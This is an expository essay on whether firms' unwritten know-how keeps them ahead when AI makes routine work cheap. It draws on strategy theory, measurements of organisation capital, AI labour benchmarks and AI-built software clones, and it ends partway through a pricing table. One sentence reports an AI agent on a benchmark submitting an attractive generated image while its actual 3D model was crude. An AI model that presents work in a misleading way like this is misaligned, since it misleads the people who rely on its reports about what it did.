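# Tacit organisational knowledge and firm advantage when AI makes routine work cheap

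## The argument and the terms it uses

Tacit organisational knowledge is the practical knowledge that people in a firm use in their work but have not put into words, and in many cases could not. Management scholars have long treated it as one source of competitive advantage, the ability to earn more than rivals in the same market through lower costs or a product that buyers value more. Generative AI has reopened the subject because any firm can now rent software that does work that once required trained staff and written procedures. One argument is that advantage will therefore move to what no firm can rent, above all the unwritten know-how a firm builds up over years, and that large established firms will stay ahead of smaller rivals because they have more of it.

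Suppose a motor insurer has handled claims in the same region for forty years. Its claims staff know which repair shops pad their bills and by roughly how much, and which disputes to settle in the first week and which to contest. Hardly any of this is in the claims manual. A second insurer is a two-year-old start-up with thirty employees. It rents the same AI models as the first at much the same price, and they draft letters, summarise repair estimates and check claims against the policy equally well for both. How much is the older insurer's experience still worth?

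### Tacit and codified knowledge

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962) had already explained how this is possible in *Tacit Knowing*, using the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts. She cannot list them and may be mistaken about what they are, yet she rides well. She attends to the ride as a whole and only relies on the acts that make it up. Nobody can attend to something and rely on it in this way at the same moment, so a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Teaching does not remove the difficulty, because the pupil has to discover for himself what the teacher cannot tell him.

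Judgement works in a similar way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until the student had learnt to apply it at the bedside. He also described how the British police built a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features. The likeness served as only one clue among others, although most people can tell a familiar face from millions at a glance. A claims handler who feels that something is off about a repair estimate is doing much the same thing, and she could name only some of the signs behind that feeling.

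Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded, so that a person who was not there can use it. The insurer's manual, its policy wordings and its database of past claims are all examples.

Business writers use "tacit" more loosely than the bicycle example suggests, applying it both to knowledge that nobody has written down and to knowledge that is hard to put into words. A claims handler could tell a colleague which repair shops pad their bills, but nobody has written it down, because nobody needed to or because the lawyers preferred not to have it in writing. Knowing when to settle is harder to explain, as riding a bicycle is. A few afternoons of interviews would get the repair shops onto paper but leave much of the judgement about settlements unrecorded. Polanyi did not think the boundary between what can and can't be put into words was fixed. He noted that motion studies can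 identify some of the movements in a manual skill, though never completely, since a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of combining them. How far AI can move the boundary is a separate question.

Codified knowledge also depends on tacit knowledge. Polanyi held that all knowledge is ultimately tacit in structure, because a statement carries no conviction until somebody understands it. Economists tend to make a milder claim. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real situations. If the start-up obtained the insurer's claims manual, it would still lack the staff's sense of when to ignore the manual's instructions. The manual would also become outdated. In the formal model of *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a firm's records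 of its own practice lose their value as new products, regulation and technology change the practice.

Codified knowledge can still be private, though discussions of AI and advantage often treat it as public. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates knowledge that anyone can use, such as published papers and openly released models, from a firm's "proprietary context", which includes its own data, its logs of unusual cases, and the models it has tuned for its own purposes. The established insurer's forty years of claims files, for example, are codified, but the start-up cannot get them. *The Capability Transfer* similarly separates general from firm-specific work. A rented tool gets better at general work whatever any one customer does, while a firm's record of its own practice grows only through its own senior staff's use of AI. Both insurers will therefore have a tool that writes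 better letters next year, but any better account of the established insurer's repair shops has to come from that insurer's own people.

### What one person knows and what a group knows

The start-up might hire away the insurer's best claims handler. It would get her mental list of repair shops and her ability to spot a bad estimate, but not the fraud investigator who has learnt to trust her hunches or the engineer who will look at a car the same afternoon because she rarely wastes his time.

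Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, built a theory of the firm on the claim that knowledge is held by individuals but also exists in the regular ways members of a group cooperate. If individuals held all of it, they argued, a firm could change what it was able to do just by replacing its staff, and hiring new workers does not have that effect.

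Some of what a group knows predates all its current members. Levitt and March (1988) observed that organisations pass on the lessons of experience without the experience itself. A new handler at the insurer learns that a certain kind of injury claim goes to a senior colleague before anyone makes an offer, but she may never hear about the lawsuit that started the habit. Levitt and March added that this collective memory is sometimes jumbled or lost, so know-how isn't always sound. For example, everyone at the insurer may still distrust a repair shop that changed hands six years ago.

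"Know-how" here means a firm's accumulated tacit knowledge, both what its people know and what lies in the way they work together. Economists often use a broader concept, organisation capital, which is durable, firm-specific knowledge that raises output and that nobody can buy separately from the firm. Organisation capital also includes recorded knowledge, such as an insurer's claims database, so measuring it does not measure know-how alone.

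### Routine work and organisational routines

Routine work consists of tasks that follow a known pattern and that someone can specify and check, such as writing a standard letter or ordinary code, or handling a claim for a cracked windscreen. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) defines organisational routines, by contrast, as "recognizable, repetitive patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors", and remarks that some of them "are not very routine". These can include new product development and the handover of patients in intensive care, where a doctor who gives the information out of its usual order may be signalling that the case needs a longer conversation. Keeping such a pattern going takes effort, and people often have to vary what they do to get the same result.

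At the insurer, drafting the settlement letter is routine work. The way a difficult claim passes from the handler to the engineer to the lawyer, including the phone calls in between, is an organisational routine. AI can draft the letter at almost no cost, but this does not settle who decides to send it. Evidence that AI does routine work well therefore does not show that it can replace an organisational routine, although the shared word "routine" makes that inference tempting.

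### Large firms and old firms

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm new to it. The incumbent is usually larger, but if a technology company with a hundred thousand staff starts selling motor insurance, it is an entrant competing with incumbents that may include a family-owned insurer with sixty employees and eighty years of experience handling claims.

Researchers generally measure firms' size or age, depending on what their data contain, and the choice can change the answer. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2010) showed this in *Who Creates Jobs?*, which addressed the long American dispute over whether small businesses create most jobs. They counted firms with fewer than 500 workers as small and firms less than ten years old as young. Nearly all new firms are small, so researchers without data on age will attribute the effects of being new to size.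 Small firms appeared to grow faster, but once they controlled for age, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda found no systematic relationship between size and growth. They also classified each new workplace by the size and age of its parent firm, so that a new branch of an old retail chain was not counted as a start-up.

Older firms and larger firms can both be expected to have a lot of know-how, but for different reasons. An older firm has had more time to learn, and some lessons about disputes come only when a case ends badly years later. A larger firm handles more cases, so an insurer with 200,000 claims a year sees the rare ones sooner. Larger firms also have more money for software and more recorded data, neither of which is know-how. If large firms gain more from AI, that alone will not show that forty years of unwritten experience was the cause.

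### The argument in five steps

The case for the established insurer runs as follows.

1. AI makes codified capabilities cheap for every firm.
2. What every firm can buy gives none of them an advantage.
3. No firm can buy know-how, or build it quickly.
4. Advantage therefore shifts to know-how.
5. Large incumbents hold more know-how than their rivals, so they stay ahead.

A codified capability is the ability to do work that rests on recorded knowledge. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) gives three reasons to think it has become cheap: suppliers sell access to their models, open-source alternatives keep multiplying, and employees can use either without programming. Step 1 fails to the extent that the codified knowledge worth having is private, like the insurer's claims files, because a cheap model then helps the insurer more than it helps the start-up.

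The second step is a common view in business strategy. The McKinsey consultants Diedrich, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *From AI table stakes to AI advantage*, "If everyone has the same advantage, it's not really an advantage." The scholars David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney argue in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* that once AI is used everywhere, it will lift whole markets but not uniquely benefit any single company. Barney, a professor of strategic management, gives the reason in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*: AI will change business so thoroughly that every firm will have to respond to it. However, step 2 fails if some firms get far more out of the same model and rivals are slow to learn how. Wingate, Burns and Barney also expect creativity to make the difference between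 firms, so know-how is not the only possible source of advantage once every firm uses AI.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The start-up can hire a handler but not the whole claims floor, and it faces other barriers to copying. The step fails if AI can extract know-how from the people who have it and put it in a form that others can rent, or if AI can reach equally good decisions without it. The consultancy BCG leans towards this view. Its *Which companies capture value from AI* lists "knowledge and expertise" among the advantages that used to feel permanent but are now fragile, and that look intact from the inside while they erode. This is a consultancy's classification, and it would need evidence from actual firms to count for much against the step.

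Step 4 depends on the idea of a complement, an input that becomes more valuable when another input becomes cheaper or more plentiful. If drafting a letter costs nothing, two insurers will differ mainly in how well they judge which letters to send. Barney and Reeves argue similarly that AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to confer one, but may amplify an advantage that rivals cannot replicate with AI. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* expects part of the value to go to businesses that use models, where "the binding constraint is organizational, not technical", and another part to hardware makers and other physical providers. Scarce know-how could therefore still earn its owner little if suppliers or customers take most of the gain, or if something else, such as creativity or capital, turns out to be scarcer.

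Only the fifth step mentions large firms, and a reader can accept the other four without it. The fifth step fails if much of what the large insurer knows suits the way insurers worked before AI, or if a small firm with a few very good people can match the large insurer in the cases that decide profits. BCG expects incumbents with true scale to pull ahead, and mid-sized incumbents to come under pressure both from them and from new firms built around AI. But it attributes the largest incumbents' advantage to scale itself, continuing flows of data, trusted relationships and physical assets. By that reasoning, the biggest insurers could stay ahead even if their claims staff's unwritten knowledge had lost most of its value.

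## Why accumulated know-how is hard for rivals to copy

Suppose the start-up insurer notices that the established insurer spends less on disputed claims and tries to match it. The first obstacle is that no single person at the established insurer has all the know-how the start-up wants to copy.

### Routines as a firm's memory

In a 1982 book, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated a firm's routines as the counterpart of a person's skills. AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, explains their view that knowledge ultimately resides in individuals but that firms "remember by doing". For example, a handler passes a suspicious claim to the engineer, who checks the chassis number first, and the handler uses his answer to decide whether to call the lawyer. Each person knows one part of the routine, and each part is the cue for the next. The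 firm remembers the routine because its people keep doing it, and can forget it if they stop.

Levitt and March list several ways routines move between firms, including imitation, education, the movement of staff, and mergers and acquisitions. Acquisition transfers the most because the buyer gets the claims handler, engineer and lawyer as a team. A start-up with enough backing could therefore buy a small insurer with an excellent claims department, but the seller would know roughly what the department was worth and could price it accordingly.

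### What a firm can buy and what it has to build

Jay Barney argued in *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986) that if the market for a resource works perfectly, its price will about equal its value in use, leaving the buyer no unusual profit. A firm gains from such a purchase only if it knew more than the other bidders or was lucky.

Barney argued in *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991) that a resource must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute to give a firm a lasting advantage. Lockett (2009), in *development of the resource based view of the firm*, explains that a valuable resource lets a firm exploit opportunities or fend off threats, and that a rare one is in limited supply. The other two conditions preserve that value and rarity. Miller and Shamsie (1996) note that a readily available substitute destroys a resource's value for the same reason that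 copying does.

Whether anybody has written the knowledge down is not part of the test. Being unwritten is at most one reason why a resource might be hard to imitate, and it doesn't help the resource meet the other conditions. The established insurer's list of repair shops that pad their bills is valuable and rare, but the start-up could draw up its own after paying for a few thousand repairs. The staff's distrust of one shop is unwritten and hard for an outsider to discover, but it is worthless because the shop changed hands six years ago. Judgement about when to settle is the most likely of the three to pass the test, provided that the start-up can't build it quickly or manage without it.

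### Why money does not make up for lost time

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) objected that Barney's earlier analysis assumed a firm could buy everything it needed. A firm cannot buy a reputation for honest dealing or the loyalty of a dealer network. It can hire labour, but it has to develop the skills specific to its own work. Dierickx and Cool compared such assets to the water in a bathtub. Spending on training or research is the flow from the tap, know-how is the level in the tub, and obsolescence is a leak. A firm can increase its spending immediately, but its know-how takes time to build up.

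They called the main difficulty "time compression diseconomies", meaning that it costs more to build the same stock in less time. They give the example of an American visitor who asks a British lord how to get such a gorgeous lawn. The lord recommends good soil, good seed, watering and mowing. The visitor thinks this is easy, until the lord tells him to keep it up for five centuries. Similarly, MBA students may learn less in a one-year programme than in a two-year one, even with twice as much of everything except time.

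A firm that tries to build know-how faster may have to spend more in total. Suppose the know-how it gains each year rises with the square root of what it spends that year. If it doubles its annual spending and halves the time, it spends the same total but gains only 71% of the know-how. To gain all of it in half the time, it must spend four times as much each year, which doubles the total bill. The square root is only an example, but any pattern of diminishing returns to annual spending makes faster learning more expensive. In claims handling, there may also be a limit on speed that money cannot remove. If an injury case takes four years to reach court, a new handler cannot find out this year whether she was right to contest it.

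A firm's existing stock of an asset can also make it easier to add more, which Dierickx and Cool called "asset mass efficiencies". Firms that already know a lot from past research are often better placed to make the next discovery. Sometimes a firm must also pass a threshold. The hardest part of building a dealer network in a new region, for example, may be getting the first few dealers. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* describes cases where the gap between early movers and imitators grows exponentially. But the conditions it lists are mostly about customers, such as products that are hard to evaluate or that gain value as more people use them. It's less clear that know-how in handling insurance claims compounds. An experienced handler may notice more in an odd case than a novice would, but she learns nothing new from routine claims such as cracked windscreens.

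One stock may also depend on another. Dierickx and Cool gave the example of manufacturers that get ideas for new products from customers' requests. These manufacturers find it harder to develop technology if they have no extensive service network to collect those requests. A start-up that never sends an engineer to a repair shop has a similar problem.

The faster know-how becomes obsolete, the smaller the leader's advantage. Suppose two insurers add know-how at the same yearly rate, one for forty years and the other for ten. If none of it goes out of date, the younger firm has a quarter as much as the older one. If 5% becomes obsolete each year, it has 46% as much. At 20% a year, it has 89% as much, so the older firm's thirty extra years of experience are worth very little. Dierickx and Cool noted that a leader can still stay ahead despite fast decay if it can replenish its know-how more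 cheaply than its rivals can.

Dierickx and Cool also warned that many processes of accumulation have none of these properties. Barney replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* that his framework still applied, because the cost of accumulating an asset can be compared with what the asset earns. The established insurer spent forty years paying salaries and bad settlements to build its judgement. If those costs were as large as the benefit, the know-how brought no net gain, even though it is hard to copy. The start-up cares only about what matching it would cost now.

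### Not knowing what causes success

Even a rival with plenty of time and money needs to know what to imitate. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) model an industry that firms enter one after another, each learning how efficient it is only after entering. Lasting differences in profit arise in the model even though there are no economies of scale and no firm has power over prices.

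A firm's high profits can fail to attract rivals when most attempts to build a similar firm fail. Suppose setting up a motor insurer costs £12 million, and one attempt in five produces a well-run firm worth £50 million while the rest produce firms worth nothing. An attempt is then worth £10 million on average, which is less than it costs, so sensible investors won't make one. The successful firm keeps earning high profits that everyone can see, and no one enters. The industry will also look unusually profitable to anyone who counts only the surviving firms.

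Lippman and Rumelt used the term "causal ambiguity" for uncertainty about what makes a firm successful. It can affect the successful firm as well as its imitators. The established insurer's managers may credit their fraud team when the actual cause is that the handlers and engineers eat lunch together. Dierickx and Cool thought an asset was nearly impossible to imitate if even its owners could not say what had produced it. The same ignorance makes it harder for the insurer to open a second claims office that works as well as the first.

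Causal ambiguity and tacit knowledge can occur separately, although writers on strategy often mention them together. A firm could have a complete 200-page manual without knowing which ten pages matter. A handler's knack for calming an angry claimant may be impossible to put into words, even though everyone in the office can see what it achieves. Lippman and Rumelt also assumed that an entrant cannot reduce the uncertainty beforehand. If a rival could learn which practices matter, for instance by analysing enough claims from enough insurers, the odds in the example would improve. At one success in four attempts, an attempt would be worth £12.5 million and entry would become profitable.

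### Practices that depend on one another

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, studied imitation with the usual barriers removed. His model includes only the number of elements in a strategy and the interactions among them. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow 1,048,576 combinations. A firm could settle each choice separately if its value did not depend on the others. Rivkin showed that when the choices do interact, finding the best combination becomes computationally intractable, meaning that no known method is sure to find it without an amount of work that grows extremely fast as elements are added.

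Firms therefore tend to improve one thing at a time, keeping each change that helps. Rivkin found that this soon leaves them stuck on a "local peak", where any one change makes matters worse even though a better combination exists. Suppose the start-up employs inexperienced handlers who need a manager's approval for every settlement, and earns £10 a claim. If it lets those handlers settle on their own, they overpay, and it earns £7. If it hires experienced handlers but keeps the approvals, its wage bill rises for little benefit, and it earns £8. Making both changes together would earn it £15, but a firm that tries them separately will drop both.

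A rival could instead copy the leader's whole strategy at once, but Rivkin found that small copying errors greatly reduce performance when the strategy's elements interact strongly. He thought this might explain why some winning strategies remain unmatched although anyone can study them, and why some still bring returns after competitors have adopted many of their most important elements.

A calculation much cruder than Rivkin's model shows how small copying errors compound. Suppose a strategy consists of 20 practices, all of which must be right, and a rival independently copies each one correctly with probability 0.95. The chance that the rival gets all 20 right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. If the rival's accuracy on each practice rises to 0.99, the chance is about 82%.

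| Chance of copying each practice correctly | 5 practices | 20 practices | 50 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |

At a copying accuracy of 0.95, the rival makes an average of one mistake per attempt, compared with one mistake every five attempts at 0.99. A small gain in accuracy therefore sharply weakens a barrier that looks strong at 0.95. Any technology that cut copying errors from one in 20 to one in 100 would more than double the rival's chance of success.

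These figures assume that a single error ruins everything, that errors are independent, and that the rival gets only one attempt. If the strategy can tolerate one mistake, the chance of success at 0.95 is 74% instead of 36%. In reality, one misunderstanding may spoil several practices together, and when mistakes cluster this way, more attempts are free of them. In the extreme case, where the rival gets either everything right or everything wrong, it succeeds 95% of the time. If the rival could find and repair half its errors, its chance would rise from 36% to 60%, but causal ambiguity makes it hard to know which practice went wrong.

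The most doubtful assumption is that the rival has the full list of 20 practices. Suppose it copies each of them with an accuracy of 0.99, but success also depends on three practices that nobody has noticed, each of which the rival happens to share with probability one half. Its chance of success then falls from 82% to about 10%, and copying the visible practices more accurately would help it little. The strength of the barrier therefore depends less on how accurately AI can reproduce described practices than on whether any person or system can discover the undescribed ones.

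Rivals can sometimes compete without copying. Dierickx and Cool described how Canon challenged Xerox in small and medium-sized photocopiers. Xerox had an extensive service network, which would have been slow and expensive to match. Canon used its research to "design service out of the product", so part of Xerox's network lost its purpose even though it was no easier to imitate. Similarly, the start-up might pay all small claims immediately and accept some padding, if it saved more on staff than it lost. It would then have little use for the repair-shop list.

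### Evidence that the asset exists

These theories explain why know-how could be hard to copy, but they don't show whether firms hold a valuable stock of it. The best-known estimate comes from Atkeson and Kehoe's *Measuring Organization Capital* (2002). In American manufacturing from 1959 to 1999, payments to workers took 72.9% of output, and Atkeson and Kehoe estimated that payments to physical capital, such as machines and buildings, took another 18.4%. The remaining 8.7% could reflect organisation capital, other unmeasured assets or monopoly profits.

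To find the part due to organisation capital, Atkeson and Kehoe used the way factories grow with age. In their model a plant's output is

$$y = zA^{1-\nu}F(k,l)^{\nu}$$

where *z* is productivity common to all plants, *A* is the productivity specific to this plant, *F* combines its capital *k* and labour *l*, and *ν* is a number below one that sets how quickly returns diminish as the plant grows. If *A* doubles, the plant can double its capital and labour and get exactly twice the output. A plant with twice the specific productivity therefore ends up twice as large, and employment figures can stand in for something that nobody observes directly. In the American data, the share of the workforce employed by a group of plants grew about sevenfold between the plants' first year and their twentieth. Atkeson and Kehoe read this as prolonged learning, and calculated that payments to organisation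 capital came to about 4% of manufacturing output, which Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, describe as value added.

That is a large sum, but the estimate depends heavily on the return that investors are assumed to require. At 5.7% a year, the figure Atkeson and Kehoe used, 8.7% is unexplained. At 8% the unexplained share would be 5.1%, and at 11.25% it would be zero. In the whole non-financial corporate sector, the same method leaves only 2.7% unexplained, so the manufacturing result may not carry over to an insurer or a law firm. The model also takes the growth of *A* as given, though that growth could come from learning on the job, a better match between workers and tasks, or newer technology. Beraja and Talamàs point out that old establishments in the United States are about three times the average size, either because organisation capital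 builds up slowly or because the weak ones closed long ago.

The 4% also does not measure competitive advantage. In the model, anyone may open a new plant, and competition continues until a new plant is expected only to cover its costs. Kehoe and Atkeson (2005), in *Modeling and Measuring Organization Capital*, describe the payments as compensation to owners for waiting while their plants grow. They estimate that these payments make up more than 40% of the payments from all intangible capital. Owners can therefore receive a great deal from accumulated knowledge without any of them earning more than a competitive return, as Barney had argued about the cost of accumulation.

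*Is knowledge really the most important strategic resource?* (Bergh, D'Oria and colleagues, 2025) pooled 348 samples containing 248,136 firm-level observations and found that knowledge resources had a stronger positive association with performance than other resources did. The association was strongest for growth, weaker for stock-market performance and weakest for financial performance, which is the measure that matters most for arguments about which firms earn more.

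RealKM's *Is knowledge really the most important strategic resource for a firm?* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis covered studies from 1990 to 2022 and counted both explicit and tacit knowledge as "knowledge resources". Culture, informal structure and internal coordination went into a separate category of intangible resources. The way people work together, which is part of what "know-how" means here, was therefore among the resources that knowledge outperformed, while databases and manuals may have counted as knowledge. The association could also run from profit to knowledge, since profitable firms can afford more research and training. The meta-analysis is much stronger evidence that knowledge matters to firms than that unwritten knowledge is what matters.

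A newer approach uses employees' descriptions of their firms. Cai, Prat and Yu (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Capital*, analysed over a million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. They scored each firm's organisational capital in each year with a language model that represents words by the contexts in which they appear. One version used a set of seed words, and another used reviews written by ChatGPT. They found that organisational capital changes slowly and is significantly linked to firm performance.

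This measure has the great merit of not starting from profits, but it is rough. The *Online Appendix to Measuring Organizational Capital* reports a correlation of only 0.49 between the measure's two main versions, although both score the same reviews. Both versions have almost no correlation with an older measure, which adds up a firm's past spending on sales and administration. At least one of the two approaches, scoring reviews or adding up spending, must be missing most of what economists mean by organisation capital. Correlations with return on assets, a standard measure of profitability, range from 0.05 to 0.13 across versions of the score.

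Staff at a profitable firm may simply write kinder reviews, and the scores do correlate with the overall star rating (0.43 to 0.65 among firms with at least five reviews). However, a firm's score in one year also predicted its average return on assets over the following four years. When Cai and colleagues controlled for the firm's existing profitability, that link shrank by roughly half but did not disappear. This is the most useful result of the three studies for the argument about advantage, because something employees notice seems to precede profits as well as follow them. That something could be know-how, but it could also be good management that a rival could copy from a textbook.

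### When "tacit knowledge" only renames unexplained profit

If the established insurer earns more than its rivals and nobody can find the reason, no evidence can disprove the claim that tacit knowledge is the cause. Nobody can observe the knowledge directly, and the only sign of it is the profit it is supposed to explain.

Strategy scholars debated a version of this problem in 2001. In *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?*, Priem and Butler (2001) criticised Barney's approach for imprecise definitions and for not determining what resources are worth. Their charge of tautology can be reconstructed from its definitions. If a valuable resource lets a firm do better, and a rare resource is one its rivals lack, then saying that valuable and rare resources let a firm do better than its rivals repeats the definitions. Barney (2001) replied under the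 same title that their direct criticisms of his article were unfounded, though he granted that they had reminded researchers of some important requirements. Priem and Butler repeated the charge in *Tautology in the resource-based view* (2001) and noted that Barney agreed that the value of a resource is determined outside the theory.

As that point of agreement shows, the claim is not circular if a researcher can identify the resource and say why it should be valuable before looking at the firm's profits. No evidence could disprove the statement that "firms with tacit knowledge do better", but a researcher could test whether insurers whose handlers predict court outcomes more accurately pay less on disputed claims.

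Know-how is harder to measure than most resources. Black and Lynch (2005), in *Measuring Organizational Capital in the New Economy*, found no consensus on what organisational capital was or how to measure it, and the near-zero correlation between the two recent measures suggests that economists still have not agreed. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, in *The Value and Ownership of Intangible Capital*, attribute part of the difficulty to the firm not wholly owning the asset, because key staff carry some of it. A measure of a firm's know-how may therefore include knowledge that its employees could take elsewhere.

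A usable measure would have to be based on something other than profit and be able to give a profitable firm a low score. For the argument about AI, it would also have to separate unwritten knowledge from private records, because the established insurer's claims database might account for its whole lead. Checking a measure against outcomes other than profit helps. Cai, Campbell and colleagues, in *The Informed Insider*, used employees' voices to measure the quality of what firms provide and found that the measure helped predict product recalls as well as profitability.

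The two insurers could run a more direct test. A researcher would take several hundred old disputes with known outcomes from a third insurer, so that neither side remembers them. Handlers from both firms would get the same files and the same AI model, but no access to their firms' databases. They would decide which claims to settle and for how much, first alone and then with their usual colleagues. Any lead the established insurer's handlers had when working alone would come from what they know individually, and any further lead with colleagues would come from how they work together. The test would underestimate the established insurer's know-how because it would miss local knowledge, such as which repair shops pad their bills. If the established insurer showed no lead at all, its managers would have to look elsewhere for the source of its profits, perhaps in its brand or its prices.

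## What cheap routine work does to a firm's advantage

Suppose the test shows that the established insurer's handlers judge disputes better than the start-up's. The value of that lead in pounds also depends on the cost of the insurer's other work, much of which AI has been making cheaper.

### How cheap routine work has become

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest AI models on general sale in late 2026, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. A settlement letter costs 16 cents if the model reads 10,000 tokens of a claim file and writes 2,000, including both its working and the finished text.

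The cost of using AI for larger jobs is harder to estimate because AI often fails at them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often it succeeds, using 240 projects, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis, that professionals had already completed. Most of the professionals were freelancers on Upwork. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software and work through many steps unaided, gets the brief and the input files. Three people compare its result with the professional's, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

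In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. More than a third of submissions were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic published a pass rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

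Some of this rise came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 had reached only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the setup, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

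A 41.3% pass rate doesn't make this kind of work cheap yet. In July the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and 15.8% of the results passed. Including the cost of failures, each acceptable result cost up to $949, compared with an average of $633 for professionals. With the same budget, a 41.3% pass rate would lower that maximum to $363, which is well below the professionals' average but still above their median of $200.

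Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of the work by GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. The human evaluators in the original study needed an average of only eleven minutes per project, but they had the professional's version to compare against, which a firm ordering something new does not have.

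The projects also differ from much of the work inside a firm. Each brief contains everything the agent needs, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with a client or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham similarly point out that the tasks in this test and two others are cut off from a company's policies, processes and strategy. A high score therefore shows that AI can do work a firm could have ordered from a stranger in writing, but it isn't evidence that AI can replace people who know things like which repair shops pad their bills.

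The Remote Labor Index probably understates how well AI can do an insurer's paperwork, because it is weighted heavily towards design, video and other visual work. Brand and Burnham also reviewed GDPval, an OpenAI test built from the tasks of 44 occupations, including writing up an insurance investigation from two field investigators' reports. By February 2026, the best model's work on GDPval was at least as good as the professional's in 74% of comparisons.

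### When a rival can copy the finished product

AI can help a developer imitate software that is already finished and on sale. TechSpot's *Software is over* reports that in October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere. A few days later, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) reported that the same project was expanding to office software.

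Video games are a similar case. Hobbyists have long practised "matching decompilation", which means writing source code that compiles into exactly the program on sale. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that a moderately sized game used to take a group of contributors years. On 15 October decomp.dev, a website where they shared this work, announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that AI had broken the community side of the hobby, because people with an AI subscription could now finish alone what had needed a group with different skills. Matching decompilation suits AI particularly well because a computer can check whether the new code produces the same program.

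These cases weaken the objection that valuable codified knowledge is often private, and so does not become cheap for every firm. A game publisher, for example, sells the program and keeps the source code private, but outsiders can now rebuild the code from the program. Recorded knowledge is safe only if outsiders cannot work it out from the product. The start-up insurer could read its rival's policy wordings and collect a few thousand quotes to work out roughly how the rival prices different drivers. It could not reconstruct the rival's claims files that way, because each claimant sees only one settlement.

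The copies are not yet as good as the originals. Downes (2026) reports in *Software is over* that the imitation of Lightroom, Adobe's photo editor, could not import the raw files from his camera. Other early users reported faults in basic functions. Thomas first promised to match Adobe fully within a month, then later said it would take months. Downes thought it might take a year, which is still far less than the decades Adobe has spent on Photoshop.

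A copy of a product does not include the knowledge that went into the original. Adobe's designers may have a good sense of what photographers will want next, and someone who clones this year's version does not acquire it. But Adobe earns money from that sense mainly between releasing a feature and facing a copy of it. If copying takes two months instead of three years, a good idea brings only two months of extra profit. Cheap copying therefore threatens know-how that ends up in a product anyone can buy and inspect. An insurer's judgement about when to settle claims is less exposed because it never appears in such a product.

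The law may protect a firm more than its know-how does. Koebler says the clones fall in a copyright grey zone. Some developers try to avoid infringement by making "clean room" copies, written without looking at the original code. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* describes Malus.sh, a website that sells such copies of open-source programs. Its founders meant it as satire, but it is a registered company with paying customers.

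Investors had marked down software firms before these copies appeared. *Who Will Win as AI Rewrites Competitive Advantage?*, an August BCG report by Nielsen, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), puts the loss in the market value of established business-software companies at about $2 trillion. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may be wrong about how many customers will switch. Still, a rival like Thomas is hard to compete with because he does not need to charge for his programs. He expects to fund them partly by selling access to AI image and video models.

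### Know-how and profit in the insurer's accounts

For example, running one motor policy for a year might cost the established insurer £50 for routine work and £30 for work that needs know-how, including losses from bad decisions. The start-up's costs might be £60 and £40. These figures exclude ordinary claim payments, which are the same for both. If the established insurer charged more than £100, the start-up could undercut it and still cover its costs. The established insurer therefore charges £100, or a penny less, and keeps £20.

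AI then cuts the cost of routine work to £5 for both of them. The last column of the table shows total profit divided by the number of policies sold before AI. It assumes that customers' total spending stays the same, so sales rise as the price falls (unit-elastic demand).

| | Established insurer's cost | Start-up's cost | Price | Profit per policy | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 + 30 = £80 | 60 + 40 = £100 | £100 | £20 | £20 |
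| AI does the routine work | 5 + 30 = £35 | 5 + 40 = £45 | £45 | £10 | £22 |
| AI also improves the start-up's judgement | 5 + 30 = £35 | 5 + 32 = £37 | £37 | £2 | £5 |

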